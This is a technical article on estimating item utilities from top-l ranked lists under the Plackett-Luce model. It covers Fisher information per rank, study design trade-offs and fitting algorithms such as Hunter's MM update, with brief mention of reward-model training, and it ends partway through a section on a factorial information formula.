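# Learning preferences from top-l rankings: list length, statistical accuracy and computational cost

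## Top-l lists and the Plackett-Luce model

Learning preferences from rankings means estimating how highly people value each item in a set from how they rank them. Statisticians have applied it to elections, car races and consumer goods, and AI developers now use it to train language models on human judgements. The designer of such a study must decide how much of the ranking to ask each judge for. A longer list gives more information about the judge's preferences but takes more effort to produce.

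Suppose a judge has four answers to the same question, A, B, C and D. The judge might compare only two of them and name the better one. Or the judge might consider all four and name the best, name the best two in order, or rank the whole set. Each of these replies is one judgement, but some reveal more of the judge's preferences than others.

### What a judge can report

Let n be the number of items in the collection, k the number shown in each judgement, and N the number of judgements. A top-l list names the best l of the k items, in order. The other k−l items all rank below the named ones, but their order among themselves is unknown. A list with l = 1 is a best-of-k choice, which is a pairwise comparison when k = 2, and a list with l = k is a full ranking. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) defines the formats in the same way, with the single winner and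 the full ranking as the two extremes.

A top-(k−1) list of k items carries the same information as a full ranking, because the one item left out must come last. With four items, there are 4 possible top-1 lists, 12 top-2 lists and 24 top-3 lists, and there are also 24 full rankings. The distinct options for l are therefore 1, 2 and 3 with four items, and only 1 with two items.

An unordered top set gives less information than a top-l list. A judge who names A and B as the best two of four items, without ranking them against each other, has given one of 6 possible replies instead of one of 12. The probability of an unordered set is the sum of the probabilities of every possible order of its items. Ma, Yi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference* that the direct calculation grows as a factorial of the set's size.

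The goal of finding the best items is separate from what judges report. An employer looking for the ten best of 1,000 applicants could do so using pairwise comparisons alone. Saha and Gopalan collect short top lists to rank all n items. The letter l stands for the length of a judge's list, not the size of the group an analyst wants to find.

### Repeated choice

To turn lists into numerical estimates, the analyst needs a model of how judges produce the lists. The Plackett-Luce model treats an order as a series of choices. Each item i has a utility u(i), which can be any real number, and a positive weight w(i) = exp(u(i)). The judge picks the first item from all k with probability proportional to its weight, then picks from the remaining items by the same rule until the list has l items.

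Write a(1), a(2), …, a(l) for the named items in order, and W(j) for the total weight of the items still on the table at pick j. The probability of the list is a product of l fractions:

P = w(a(1))/W(1) × w(a(2))/W(2) × … × w(a(l))/W(l)

*PLMIX* (2016), a paper on software for fitting such data, describes this process as drawing items from an urn without replacement. The weights of the unnamed items appear in every denominator but in no numerator, so even an item that no judge names affects the fit.

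If the four answers A, B, C and D have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, the judge names A first with probability 4/10. The remaining weights add up to 6, so B comes second with probability 3/6, and the top-2 list "A, B" has probability 4/10 × 3/6 = 1/5. Adding C in third place multiplies this by 2/3. D is then certain to come fourth, so adding it leaves the probability unchanged, which is why l = k−1 and l = k are equivalent.

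| Report | Possible reports | Example | Probability of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison of A and B | 2 | A | 4/7 ≈ 0.571 |
| Best-of-4 choice | 4 | A | 4/10 = 0.400 |
| Top-2 list | 12 | A, B | 1/5 = 0.200 |
| Top-3 list | 24 | A, B, C | 2/15 ≈ 0.133 |
| Full ranking | 24 | A, B, C, D | 2/15 ≈ 0.133 |
| Unordered top set of two | 6 | A and B | 13/35 ≈ 0.371 |

The last row is the sum of two probabilities, 1/5 for "A, B" and 3/10 × 4/7 = 6/35 for "B, A". Judgements can differ widely under this model. The most likely full ranking has probability 2/15, and its reverse, D, C, B, A, has probability 1/105.

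The first row is an instance of the Bradley-Terry model, which is Plackett-Luce for two items. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, traces it back before Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper to work by Zermelo in 1929. The general rule for choosing one item from a set comes from Luce's 1959 monograph. Plackett (1975), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, started from whole orders and applied the results to voting data, among other things. Dansie (1988), in a thesis also called *The Analysis of Permutations*, describes Plackett's series of models, each of which adds parameters for associations between larger groups of items. For four items, the models have 3, 11 and 23 parameters. The simplest is now called the Plackett-Luce model. The most complex can reproduce any set of probabilities over the 24 orders, whereas the Plackett-Luce model is simple because it rules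 out most of the patterns that rankings could show.

### A race between clocks

The same probabilities arise without any choosing if each item has an alarm clock that rings after a random time and the items are ranked in the order their clocks ring. The times are independent and exponentially distributed, with each item's weight as its rate, so A's clock rings after a quarter of a time unit on average and D's after one unit.

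A's clock rings at time t with density 4·exp(−4t), and the probability that the other three have not yet rung is exp(−6t), because their rates add up to 6. Integrating the product 4·exp(−10t) over all t gives the probability that A rings first, which is 4/10, the same fraction as before. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so after A rings, the remaining clocks behave as if they had just started. B therefore rings before C and D with probability 3/6.

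A top-l list then records the order of the first l rings; the later rings still happen but are not recorded. *Bayesian mixture of Plackett-Luce models for partially ranked data* (2015) states that the probability of a top-l list is the sum of the full-ranking probabilities over all possible orders of the unnamed items. For "A, B", the two possible full rankings have probabilities 2/15 and 1/15, which sum to 1/5.

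Hajek, Oh and Xu, in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, use the clocks to show that Plackett-Luce is a random utility model, meaning a model in which judges rank items by utility plus random noise. The negative logarithm of an item's ringing time is its utility plus noise, so the item whose clock rings first has the highest score. Plackett-Luce is the random utility model whose noise follows the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

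The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed normal noise in 1927, and for pairwise comparisons it gives almost the same predictions as Gumbel noise. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that pairs cannot single out the Gumbel distribution, since other noise distributions reproduce the Bradley-Terry probabilities exactly. Once judges also choose from sets of three, only Gumbel noise reproduces the model's probabilities, provided the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item. An analyst who has only pairs can therefore leave the shape of the noise partly unspecified, but it begins to matter with larger sets.

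Yellott also discusses Luce's 1959 finding that the model can give different probabilities when judges choose the worst item first instead of the best. Suppose judges picked the worst answer first, using the reciprocal weights 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. For any two answers, the probabilities would be the same as when picking the better one, but they would differ for all four. These judges would name D as worst with probability 0.48, whereas D finishes last with probability of about 0.55 under best-first choice. Luce showed that the two methods agree only when every item is equally likely to win. A list of the two worst answers therefore needs a different formula from a list of the two best.

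### Luce's axiom and pooling

Studies rarely show every judge the same set or ask every judge for the same length. Whether such mixed data can support one set of utilities depends on a property that Luce stated as an axiom. Take a set T, a smaller set S inside it and an item r in S. If no pairwise preference is certain, then

P(r is the best of T) = P(the best of T lies in S) × P(r is the best of S).

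Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, illustrates the axiom with soft drinks. The chance that Coke is someone's favourite among Coke, Pepsi, 7-up and Sprite is the chance that the favourite is a cola times the chance that the person prefers Coke to Pepsi. With the four answers, the best one is A or B with probability 7/10 and A beats B with probability 4/7, so the product is 4/10, the probability that A is best. Luce proved that the axiom holds exactly when each item has a fixed weight and judges choose in proportion to weight. The odds of A against B are then 4 to 3 in any set that contains both.

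This is a strong claim about judges. It seems natural in Yellott's example, where someone choosing between coffee, tea and milk should be no more likely to take coffee when offered ten identical cups of each instead of one. But if a copy of answer A is added to the pair A and B, the model raises the probability that A or its copy wins from 4/7 to 8/11, which many people will find implausible for a real judge. Luce's axiom also concerns choice probabilities for every possible subset, while real datasets cover only some subsets. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, work out what the rule requires when the data are incomplete in this way.

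If the axiom does hold, an analyst can use the same weights for lists drawn from different sets of items. Hunter proves this by deleting one item at a time. For example, a judge who ranks all four answers and puts A above B and B above C could place D last, third, second or first. These rankings have probabilities 0.133, 0.067, 0.040 and 0.027, which add up to 4/15. A judge who never saw D would produce "A, B, C" with probability 4/9 × 3/5, which is also 4/15, so including D doesn't change how the other three compare. Hunter gives the example of athletics, where a whole season of meets between different teams could be combined into one estimate of each team's strength.

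Pooling requires a record of what each judge saw. "A, B" has probability 4/7 as a ranking of two items but 1/5 as the top of a list of four, because a judge who saw four items also placed A and B above C and D. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) classifies the software of the time by this distinction. The packages PlackettLuce and choix accepted only complete rankings of subsets, while PLMIX accepted only top lists. Entering a top-2 list into PlackettLuce or choix would discard the comparisons with C and D without warning.

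*A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) allows the set size and list length to vary between judgements, but assumes that neither depends on the utilities. This assumption holds if a researcher fixes l in advance, but may fail if voters choose how many candidates to rank, since those who stop after one name could have different tastes from those who rank six. For such data, *Statistical Models of Top-k Partial Orders* (2024) fits separate Plackett-Luce parameters for each list length and pulls the parameters of neighbouring lengths towards each other.

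### Fitting the utilities, and what the data can fix

The likelihood of a set of utilities is the probability that they give to the lists the judges actually produced. For independent judgements it is the product of the list probabilities, and analysts usually work with its logarithm:

log-likelihood = sum over all judgements, and over picks j = 1 to l within each, of [u(a(j)) − log W(j)]

Judgements of any length and set size enter this sum in the same way, with one bracket for each pick. Suppose one judge reports "A, B" as the best two of all four, a second names C as the best of B, C and D, and a third prefers B to A. If A, B, C and D have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, the joint probability of these reports is 1/5 × 1/3 × 3/7 = 1/35. Equal weights would give 1/12 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/72, so the reports are about twice as probable under the first set of weights. The maximum likelihood estimate is the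 set of utilities that makes the reports most probable.

However, the lists depend only on differences between utilities, so no amount of data can determine the utilities themselves. Multiplying all four weights by ten adds the same constant to every utility and leaves every fraction unchanged. The analyst therefore has to fix the zero by convention. Han and Xu, like Hajek and colleagues, make the utilities sum to zero, which turns the weights 4, 3, 2, 1 into utilities of about 0.59, 0.30, −0.10 and −0.79.

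Even the differences between utilities may have no finite estimate. For the three judgements above, the likelihood has no maximum at finite utilities, because no judge placed D above anything. D's weight occurs only in denominators, so lowering it always makes the data more probable, and the estimate of D's utility goes to minus infinity. Hunter gives the general condition for rankings, which goes back to work by Ford in 1957. It requires that, however the items are divided into two groups, each group contains an item that at least one judge placed above an item in the other. If no judge compares the two groups, the data don't determine the gap between their utilities. If one group wins every comparison, the estimated gap grows without limit.

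Short lists make this condition harder to meet. Hunter fitted the model to the 36 car races of the 2002 NASCAR season, in which 87 drivers took part. With complete finishing orders, he had to remove only four drivers, who had come last in every race they entered. If Hunter had known only the winners, at most 36 drivers could have appeared in the data, and at least 51 of the 87 would have had no finite estimate.

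When the condition holds, the log-likelihood has a unique maximum. It is also concave in the utilities, so an ascent method cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. According to Han and Xu, at the maximum, the number of lists that include each item equals the number the fitted model predicts, which is the sum of the item's selection probabilities over every pick for which it was still available. For example, if ten judges each choose the best of the same four answers and the answers win 4, 3, 2 and 1 times, the fitted weights are proportional to those counts.

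These properties help explain why the Plackett-Luce model is used in learning from human feedback, where the aim is to train a reward model on preferences so that it can score another AI system's outputs. Han and Xu mention fine-tuning large language models as a recent use of Plackett-Luce, and attribute its popularity to its balance between complexity and ease of computation. A neural network computes the utility of each answer, and the developer adjusts the network to raise the log-likelihood. Most answers appear in only one judgement, and judges usually compare answers to the same question, so if each answer had its own separate utility, the comparisons would fall far short of Ford's condition. The network avoids this problem by generalising from one set of answers to similar ones. The zero of its scores is still arbitrary, and comparisons within a question give no direct evidence about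 how answers to different questions compare.

Han and Xu prove that the maximum likelihood estimate is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true utilities as the data accumulate, for best-of-k choices, full rankings and anything in between. Their proof assumes that utilities and set sizes are bounded and that comparisons link the items densely and evenly enough. Under these conditions, list length does not change what the estimates converge to, but it does change how quickly the error shrinks, which statisticians measure by the Fisher information in each pick.

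## How much each further rank tells

Fisher information measures how strongly the probabilities of the judges' possible lists respond to a change in the utilities. If a small change in an item's utility would hardly affect these probabilities, a wide range of values fits the data about equally well, and the utility can't be estimated precisely. Information from independent judgements adds up, and the inverse of the total is a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate, called the Cramér-Rao bound. Doubling the information halves this limit, which reduces the smallest possible standard error by about 30%.

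### The information in one pick

Suppose a judge picks one item from a set and chooses item i with probability p(i). The derivative of the log-probability of the pick with respect to u(i) is 1 − p(i) if the judge picks i, and −p(i) otherwise. It averages to zero, and its variance, p(i) × (1 − p(i)), is the pick's information about u(i). Adding this up over all the items in the set gives

information in one pick = 1 − (sum of p(i)² over the items)

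This is also the probability that two judges, choosing independently from the same set, would pick different items. When nearly all judges agree on a choice, it carries little information, because a large utility gap and a very large one lead to almost the same choices.

If the set has m items with equal utilities, every p(i) is 1/m and the information in the pick is 1 − 1/m. That is 0.5 for a pair, 0.75 for four items and 0.99 for a hundred. A judge who names only the best item therefore never provides more than twice the information of a comparison between two items of equal utility, however large the set.

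### Adding up a list

In the Plackett-Luce model, each later pick follows the same rule among the items that remain. The derivatives from successive picks are uncorrelated, so the information in the picks adds up too. With equal utilities, a top-l list of k items consists of a choice among k items, then one among k−1, and so on for l picks:

information in a top-l list = (1 − 1/k) + (1 − 1/(k−1)) + … + (1 − 1/(k−l+1)) = l − (H_k − H_(k−l))

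Here H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, and H_0 = 0. For a full ranking, the formula reduces to k − H_k, whether l is k−1 or k. Hajek and colleagues derive the full-ranking case, and Khetan and Oh (2016) extend it to top-l lists in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*.

| Items shown (k) | List length (l) | Added by the last rank named | Information in the list | Equivalent number of random pairs |
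|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.42 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 3 (full ranking) | 0.50 | 1.92 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.86 | 2.62 | 5.2 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.80 | 4.25 | 8.5 |
| 9 | 8 (full ranking) | 0.50 | 6.17 | 12.3 |

With nine items, the second and third ranks each give almost as much information as the first, and the information from each further rank falls noticeably only near the bottom. Even the last informative rank gives as much information as a new pairwise comparison, because it compares the two remaining items. Each informative rank contributes between 0.5 and 1, so counting these ranks gives the total information to within a factor of two. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* and *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) find a similar l-fold gain for learners who choose their questions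 as they go.

The last column divides each list's information by 0.5, the information in one pair. This conversion is exact when utilities are equal, because a list and pairs drawn at random from the same items both spread their information evenly over all the differences between items. A full ranking of four items determines six pairwise comparisons but carries only as much information as 3.8 independent pairs. A full ranking of nine determines 36 comparisons but is equivalent to only 12.3 pairs. Counting the comparisons within a ranking as independent overstates the evidence, because once the judge has put A above B and B above C, it follows that A is above C.

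The formula's predictions closely match simulations by Han and Xu, in which the utilities were close but unequal. They drew 1,000 utilities between −0.5 and 0.5, so that the best item would beat the worst about 73% of the time, and simulated around 39,800 judgements of five items each. The average standard deviation of an estimate was 0.234 from best-of-5 choices, 0.166 from top-2 lists and 0.124 from full rankings. The formula gives information of 0.80, 1.55 and 2.72 for these reports. Starting from 0.234, it predicts standard deviations of 0.168 and 0.127 for the two longer lists, within about 3% of the simulated values. It is equally accurate for their other simulation, which mixed sets of three to six items.

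### When some items are far ahead

The formula can fail badly if the utilities are far apart. With three items of weights 98, 1 and 1, the first pick carries information of 1 − (0.98² + 0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.04, compared with 0.67 for three equal items. In 98% of cases the judge picks the favourite first, and the second pick is then an even choice between the other two, which carries 0.5. In the other 2%, the favourite is almost certain to be picked second, so that pick carries only 0.02. On average the second pick carries 0.49, which is 93% of the information in the list.

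These totals combine information about two different gaps. To estimate the gap between the two weak items with a standard error of 0.2, a researcher would need about 100 full rankings or about 5,000 best-of-3 choices, since each weak item wins only once in a hundred judgements. To estimate the favourite's average lead over the other two with the same standard error, the researcher would need about 1,260 full rankings or 1,280 best-of-3 choices. The second rank adds little here because the favourite has usually been ranked first already. Whether a further rank is worth asking for therefore depends on which gap the researcher wants to estimate.

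Milder differences in utility have much less effect on the total information. For the four answers A, B, C and D with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, the information in lists of one, two and three answers is 0.70, 1.30 and 1.71. The values for the longer lists are around a tenth below those for equal utilities. The division of the information among the answers changes more. Han and Xu give a formula for the information about a single item at any utilities. It sums, over the ranks, the probability that the item takes that rank multiplied by the probability that it would have lost the same choice.

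| Report | Information about A | Information about D |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 choice | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Top-2 list | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Full ranking | 0.44 | 0.36 |

A full ranking gives less than twice as much information as a single choice about A, the best answer, but roughly four times as much about D, the worst. Weak items seldom appear on short lists, so these lists give poor estimates of their utilities. A list that omits D shows that D is worse than the named items, but gives little information about how much worse.

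Khetan and Oh simulated this effect with 1,024 items, whose utilities ranged from −2 to 2, and 16,000 judgements of 128 items each. In one version, each judgement showed which items took the top 16 places. In another, it showed which items took 16 places chosen at random from the whole ranking, and which other items fell between those places. The error was about the same for every item with the random places, but with the top 16 it was larger overall and much larger for items of low utility. If low-utility items matter, researchers who can ask for only a few ranks may do better to spread them out.

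In a small study, weak items may have no finite estimate. Han and Xu found that no maximum likelihood estimate existed for the best-of-k choices in 3 of 300 simulated experiments, whereas one always existed for top-2 lists and full rankings.

The same weakness appears when the aim is to order the items instead of estimating their utilities. In *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026) consider a learner who repeatedly shows a judge the same k items and may misplace two of them only if their utilities differ by less than a chosen tolerance. With full rankings, the number of judgements required grows only logarithmically with k. If the judge names just the winner, the number depends on the smallest winning probability in the set, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this. Their result covers a wide family of noise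 distributions, including normal noise, so rare winners cause this problem in models other than Plackett-Luce too.

Rough estimates for the lower items may be good enough for a researcher who wants only the best few. A researcher who wants to rank the whole collection, or to score items so that bad ones are distinguished from very bad ones, needs the lower ranks.

### Judgements, items shown or seconds

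Under the model, a longer list from the same set always gives more information per judgement. But judges have to read the items and decide on their order, and the best format can change when the budget includes this work.

Suppose the judgements cover all n items evenly. Their total information then divides equally among the n − 1 independent differences between utilities, and the expected squared errors of the n estimates add up to at least

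(n − 1)² / (N × information per judgement)

The table applies this to 1,000 items of equal utility, with a target root mean squared error of 0.2 per item. The hours are invented for illustration. With slow reading, a judge takes 30 seconds to read each item and 10 seconds to name each rank, as might happen with long essays. With slow naming, reading each item takes 5 seconds and naming each rank takes 60 seconds, as with short texts that are hard to tell apart.

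| Report | Judgements | Items shown | Hours, slow reading | Hours, slow naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 49,900 | 99,800 | 970 | 970 |
| Best-of-4 choice | 33,300 | 133,100 | 1,200 | 740 |
| Top-2 list of four | 17,600 | 70,400 | 680 | 680 |
| Full ranking of four | 13,000 | 52,100 | 540 | 720 |

Best-of-4 choices need fewer judgements than pairs but show more items, so they take more hours if reading is slow and fewer if naming is slow. Full rankings have the lowest figure in every column except the last, where top-2 lists take slightly less time.

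A full ranking of k items gives 1 − H_k/k of information per item shown, which is 0.48 for four items and 0.69 for nine, compared with 0.25 for a pair. Asking only for the best item gives less than a pair, and the figure falls as the set grows, from 0.19 for four items to 0.10 for nine, so most of the judge's reading of a large set is wasted. To give more information per item than pairs do, a judge must rank at least the top two of four items or the top three of nine.

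Hajek and colleagues simulated the effect of set size while keeping their budget, the total number of items shown, constant. They generated full rankings of 1,024 items and split them at random into rankings of smaller sets. Going from full rankings to pairs increased the squared error about fourfold when all utilities were equal, as the formula predicts, and about sixfold when utilities ranged from −2 to 2. In the second case, many random pairs match a strong item with a weak one, which lowers the average information in a pair from 0.50 to about 0.33. A ranking of all 1,024 items loses less information because it also compares each item with many items of similar utility.

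Counting seconds can also mislead, because a hurried judgement may provide less information than a careful one. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models inattention as a factor that shrinks the utility gap the judge responds to. For small gaps, information falls with the square of that factor, so a judge who is half as attentive provides about a quarter of the information per comparison. If judges rush through the lower ranks, the formula overstates how much information those ranks provide.

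### Which items to show together

The estimates also depend on which items appear together in a judgement. Hajek and colleagues represent this with a comparison graph, in which each item is a point and a line joins two items if some judge saw both. A judgement of k items adds 1/(k−1) to the weight of the line between each pair of them. The weights of an item's lines therefore add up to the number of judgements that included it.

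The graph has n − 1 eigenvalues that matter, written λ(2), …, λ(n) from smallest to largest. Each measures how well the judgements connect the items along one independent pattern of utility differences. For full rankings of k items, the Cramér-Rao bound on the total squared error is

(1/λ(2) + 1/λ(3) + … + 1/λ(n)) / (1 − H_k/k)

The eigenvalues add up to Nk, the total number of items shown, however the researcher arranges the sets. The sum of their reciprocals is smallest when the eigenvalues are all equal. The bound then becomes the formula used for the table above. A bottleneck in the graph makes λ(2) small and the error large. If no judgement links two groups of items, λ(2) is zero and the bound is infinite.

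For example, a researcher could compare 100 items in a chain, the first with the second, the second with the third and so on, using each pair equally often. Every item would take part, but the estimated gap between the first and last items would accumulate the errors from all 99 pairs. With equal utilities, the bound for a chain of n items is (n+1)/3 times the bound for an even spread over all pairs, so the chain of 100 would need about 34 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

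Random assignment avoids such bottlenecks without planning. If the researcher draws each set uniformly from the whole collection, then with high probability all the relevant eigenvalues are of order Nk/n, provided the total number of showings, Nk, is at least about n log n. This many are needed partly because random draws would otherwise miss some items. With 1,000 items, around 6,900 showings bring the expected number of missed items down to one. Larger sets help to connect the graph, but list length has no effect on which items appear together.

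### What the bounds prove

Hajek and colleagues prove two lower bounds on the error and an upper bound on the error of maximum likelihood. For all three, they assume that the utilities lie between −b and b for some fixed b.

The oracle bound assumes an analyst who sees the judges' hidden scores, meaning each item's utility plus its noise. An analyst who sees only rankings can do no better. For the Plackett-Luce model, the worst-case expected squared error is at least about (n−1)²/(2Nk) when data are plentiful. This holds for every estimator, biased or not, and for every way of assigning items to judges. Similar bounds, with different constants, hold for other random utility models. The number of items shown must therefore grow at least in proportion to n if the average error per item is to vanish. But the oracle bound does not depend on list length, because it assumes the analyst sees every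 score in the set even if the judge names only the winner.

When the noise is Gumbel, the hidden scores carry one unit of information per item shown, so 1 − H_k/k can be read as the share of that information that remains when the analyst sees only the full ranking of the k items. This share is 25% for two items, 48% for four, 69% for nine and 95% for a hundred.

Khetan and Oh prove a version of the Cramér-Rao bound for top-l lists that depends on list length. But it covers only unbiased estimators, and maximum likelihood is generally biased in small samples. Hajek and colleagues suspected that a bound of the same order holds for every estimator, but had no proof.

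For full rankings of randomly assigned sets, their upper bound on the squared error of maximum likelihood is a constant times n² log n/(Nk), and it holds with high probability. Random assignment is nearly optimal in the sense that, given the oracle bound, no other estimator or assignment scheme can improve on maximum likelihood with random assignment by more than a factor of order log n. The constant is 2,048 × exp(8b) for sets larger than two, which exceeds ten billion when b is 2, so the bound is a guide to how the error varies with n, N and k but is useless for predicting its size. In the simulations, the error was far less sensitive to b than the bound is, and it stayed close to the Cramér-Rao limit. But with utilities between −2 and 2 and only 16 pairwise comparisons per item, no finite estimate existed.

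For rankings of the entire collection, where k equals n, Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander (2023) remove the logarithm in *Learning Rich Rankings*. They show that the expected squared error of maximum likelihood is at most a constant times n/N, which matches the lower bound apart from the constant. They also point out that the earlier upper bound limits only a quantile of the error, so it does not rule out rare, very large errors that would raise the average.

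Khetan and Oh study an estimator that splits top-l lists into weighted pairs. They prove that its average squared error per item is at most a constant times n log n/(Nl). This bound matches their Cramér-Rao lower bound up to a constant and a logarithmic factor if the sets connect the items well. The total number of ranks named, Nl, therefore determines how the error shrinks. But the constants are unknown, so we can't tell from this result or the bounds for full rankings whether a third rank is worth asking for.

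The finer comparisons in this section rest on large-sample theory. Han and Xu prove that, as the collection of items and the data grow, the error of each maximum likelihood estimate approaches a normal distribution whose variance is the inverse of the information about that item. This result requires conditions similar to those of their consistency proof, but with a more evenly balanced comparison graph. Under these conditions, the information ratios between different list lengths are exact in the limit, including the gain of about 35% from a third rank when four items have equal utilities.

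## What longer lists cost to fit

Fitting the Plackett-Luce model involves finding the utilities that make the judges' lists most probable, then computing the standard errors of those estimates. Longer lists add little computation to finding the utilities. For the standard errors, one published formula has 14 terms when judges choose the best of 14 items and about 87 billion when they rank all 14, but other methods give practically the same standard errors without summing so many terms.

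### The cost of one list

The likelihood of a full ranking of 14 items requires only the probability of the order that the judge gave, not of all 87 billion or so possible orders. Most of the computation goes into the denominators W(1), …, W(l), the total weights of the items not yet picked at each stage. Adding up each total from scratch would take 14 + 13 + … + 2 = 104 steps. However, W(2) is W(1) minus the weight of the first item picked, and each later total can be found from the previous one in the same way. *Bayesian mixture of Plackett-Luce models for partially ranked data* writes the denominators in this form. With k items, the first total takes k steps and each pick takes about one more, so a top-l list takes about k + l steps.

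For the list "A, B" with item weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first total is 10, and subtracting A's weight leaves 6. If one item has a weight many orders of magnitude larger than the others, the subtraction can lose digits to rounding. A program can avoid this by summing the weights of the unlisted items first, then adding those of the listed items from last to first, which gives 3, then 6, then 10.

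By this count, a best-of-14 choice takes about 15 steps to evaluate and a full ranking about 27. The full ranking takes less than twice as many steps but carries more than 11 times as much information if the utilities are equal. When a neural network computes the utilities, running it on all 14 items takes far more computation than either evaluation.

### Hunter's update

Because the log-likelihood is concave in the utilities, a suitable climbing method will reach the maximum if there is one. No general formula gives the maximum directly, since each denominator mixes the weights of several items. Hunter separates them with an inequality that holds for any positive x and y:

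−log x ≥ 1 − log y − x/y

The two sides are equal when x = y. Let y be the value of a denominator at the current weights and x its value at some new weights. Replacing −log x with the right-hand side for every denominator gives a simpler function, which lies below the log-likelihood and touches it at the current weights. Any step that raises the simpler function therefore raises the log-likelihood too. In the simpler function the weights no longer mix, so each has its own maximum:

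new w(i) = (number of lists that name i) / (sum of 1/W over all picks for which i was available)

Hunter calls this a minorization-maximization (MM) algorithm because each round builds a lower bound and then maximises it. He states the update for full rankings, but the same derivation applies to top-l lists if the sum stops after l picks.

Suppose three judges each see all four answers and report the top-2 lists "A, B", "A, C" and "D, A". With all weights starting at 1, every first pick has W = 4 and every second pick has W = 3. A was available for all three first picks but only one second pick, so its sum is 3/4 + 1/3 = 13/12.

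| Answer | Lists that name it | Sum of 1/W | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 13/12 | 2.77 |
| B | 1 | 21/12 | 0.57 |
| C | 1 | 21/12 | 0.57 |
| D | 1 | 17/12 | 0.71 |

B, C and D each appear on one list, but D gets a higher weight because it was the first choice on its list. This round raises the joint probability of the three lists from 1/1,728 to about 1/269, close to the maximum of about 1/233. The weights converge more slowly. The ratio of A's weight to B's is 4.8 after one round, then 6.6, 7.5 and 7.9 after the next three. Each round roughly halves the remaining gap to the limit of 8.4.

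Hunter proves that the algorithm converges to the maximum likelihood estimate from any starting point, provided a finite estimate exists. On the NASCAR data, with 83 drivers and finishing orders of 42 or 43 cars, it took 26 rounds and 0.22 million arithmetic operations. It does not have to enumerate the roughly 6 × 10^52 possible orders of 43 cars. Hunter also tried the Newton-Raphson method, which uses second derivatives to take larger steps. It took ten rounds but 14.45 million operations, because each round inverts an 82-by-82 matrix. In four of those rounds the Newton-Raphson step failed to raise the likelihood, so Hunter's program took an MM step instead.

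The NASCAR fit was unusually quick. Hunter warns that MM algorithms often need several hundred rounds. *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) shows that MM converges at essentially the same rate as gradient ascent, which moves the utilities in the direction of steepest increase. The two can still differ by large constant factors. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares them on pairwise data by counting full passes through the data. MM needed far fewer passes on three real datasets, but gradient ascent was more competitive on evenly connected simulated data. Newman's 2023 rearrangement of the MM update needed the fewest passes in every case, and a later paper extended it to Plackett-Luce. Gradient ascent did worst where the comparison graph had bottlenecks or where some items had far more comparisons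 than others, so the choice of which items to show together affects computation as well as accuracy.

Researchers disagree about which method is fastest for longer lists. Maystre and Grossglauser reported in 2015 that MM was slower than their spectral method, which finds the weights from the long-run behaviour of a random walk between items. *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling* (2023) reports experiments with conflicting results. It also proves that Hunter's update is algebraically the same as Sinkhorn's algorithm, a method for rescaling the rows and columns of a table until they match given totals.

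The quality of the software may affect fitting time more than the length of the lists does. *Modelling rankings in R* compares packages on 5,000 full rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Three packages that used the same algorithm, MM, took 0.1, 1.4 and 23 seconds.

### When no finite estimate exists

None of these methods can give finite estimates for every item if the likelihood has no maximum. An item that no list names has never ranked above another, so the data violate Ford's condition for a finite estimate (strong connectivity). In Hunter's update, the item's numerator is zero, so the first round sets its weight to zero and its utility to minus infinity. Short lists leave out more items. If all utilities are equal and an item appears in s judgements, the chance that no judge names it is (1 − l/k)^s. Suppose each of 1,000 such items appears in ten judgements, with four items per judgement.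 Best-of-4 choices would leave about 56 items without a finite estimate for this reason alone, top-2 lists would leave about one, and full rankings would almost certainly leave none.

Weak items are at greater risk of having no finite log-weight estimate, but longer lists reduce that risk. If 20 judges rank answers A, B, C and D, with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, the chance that none of them puts D first is 12%. The chance that none puts D in the top two is 0.5%, and the chance that all of them put it last is less than one in 100,000. Longer lists don't help with an item that every judge ranks first, because its estimate is infinite at any list length.

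To satisfy Ford's condition, an analyst can drop the offending items or add a small amount of invented data. By default, the R package PlackettLuce adds an imaginary item with a fixed weight and gives every real item half a win and half a loss against it, which is enough to satisfy the condition. A Bayesian prior has a similar effect. *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (2010) reinterprets Hunter's update as an EM algorithm, a standard method for models with hidden variables. The prior that Fang and colleagues describe changes the update only by adding one constant to its numerator and another to its denominator.

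These remedies always produce an estimate, but for an item that no judge named, the estimate depends heavily on the invented data. The real data show only that the item's utility is low, and any low enough value, down to minus infinity, fits them equally well. In a small example with five comparisons, *Modelling rankings in R* finds that the package's default setting also changes the estimates for other items considerably. This effect shrinks as the number of judgements grows, but more slowly with short lists because each one contains less information.

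### The factorial formula

The standard error of an estimate depends on the information about that item. Written out for one judgement, the formula that Han and Xu give is

information about i = sum of P(the items in s come first, in that order, followed by i) × (1 − P(i wins among the items left after s))

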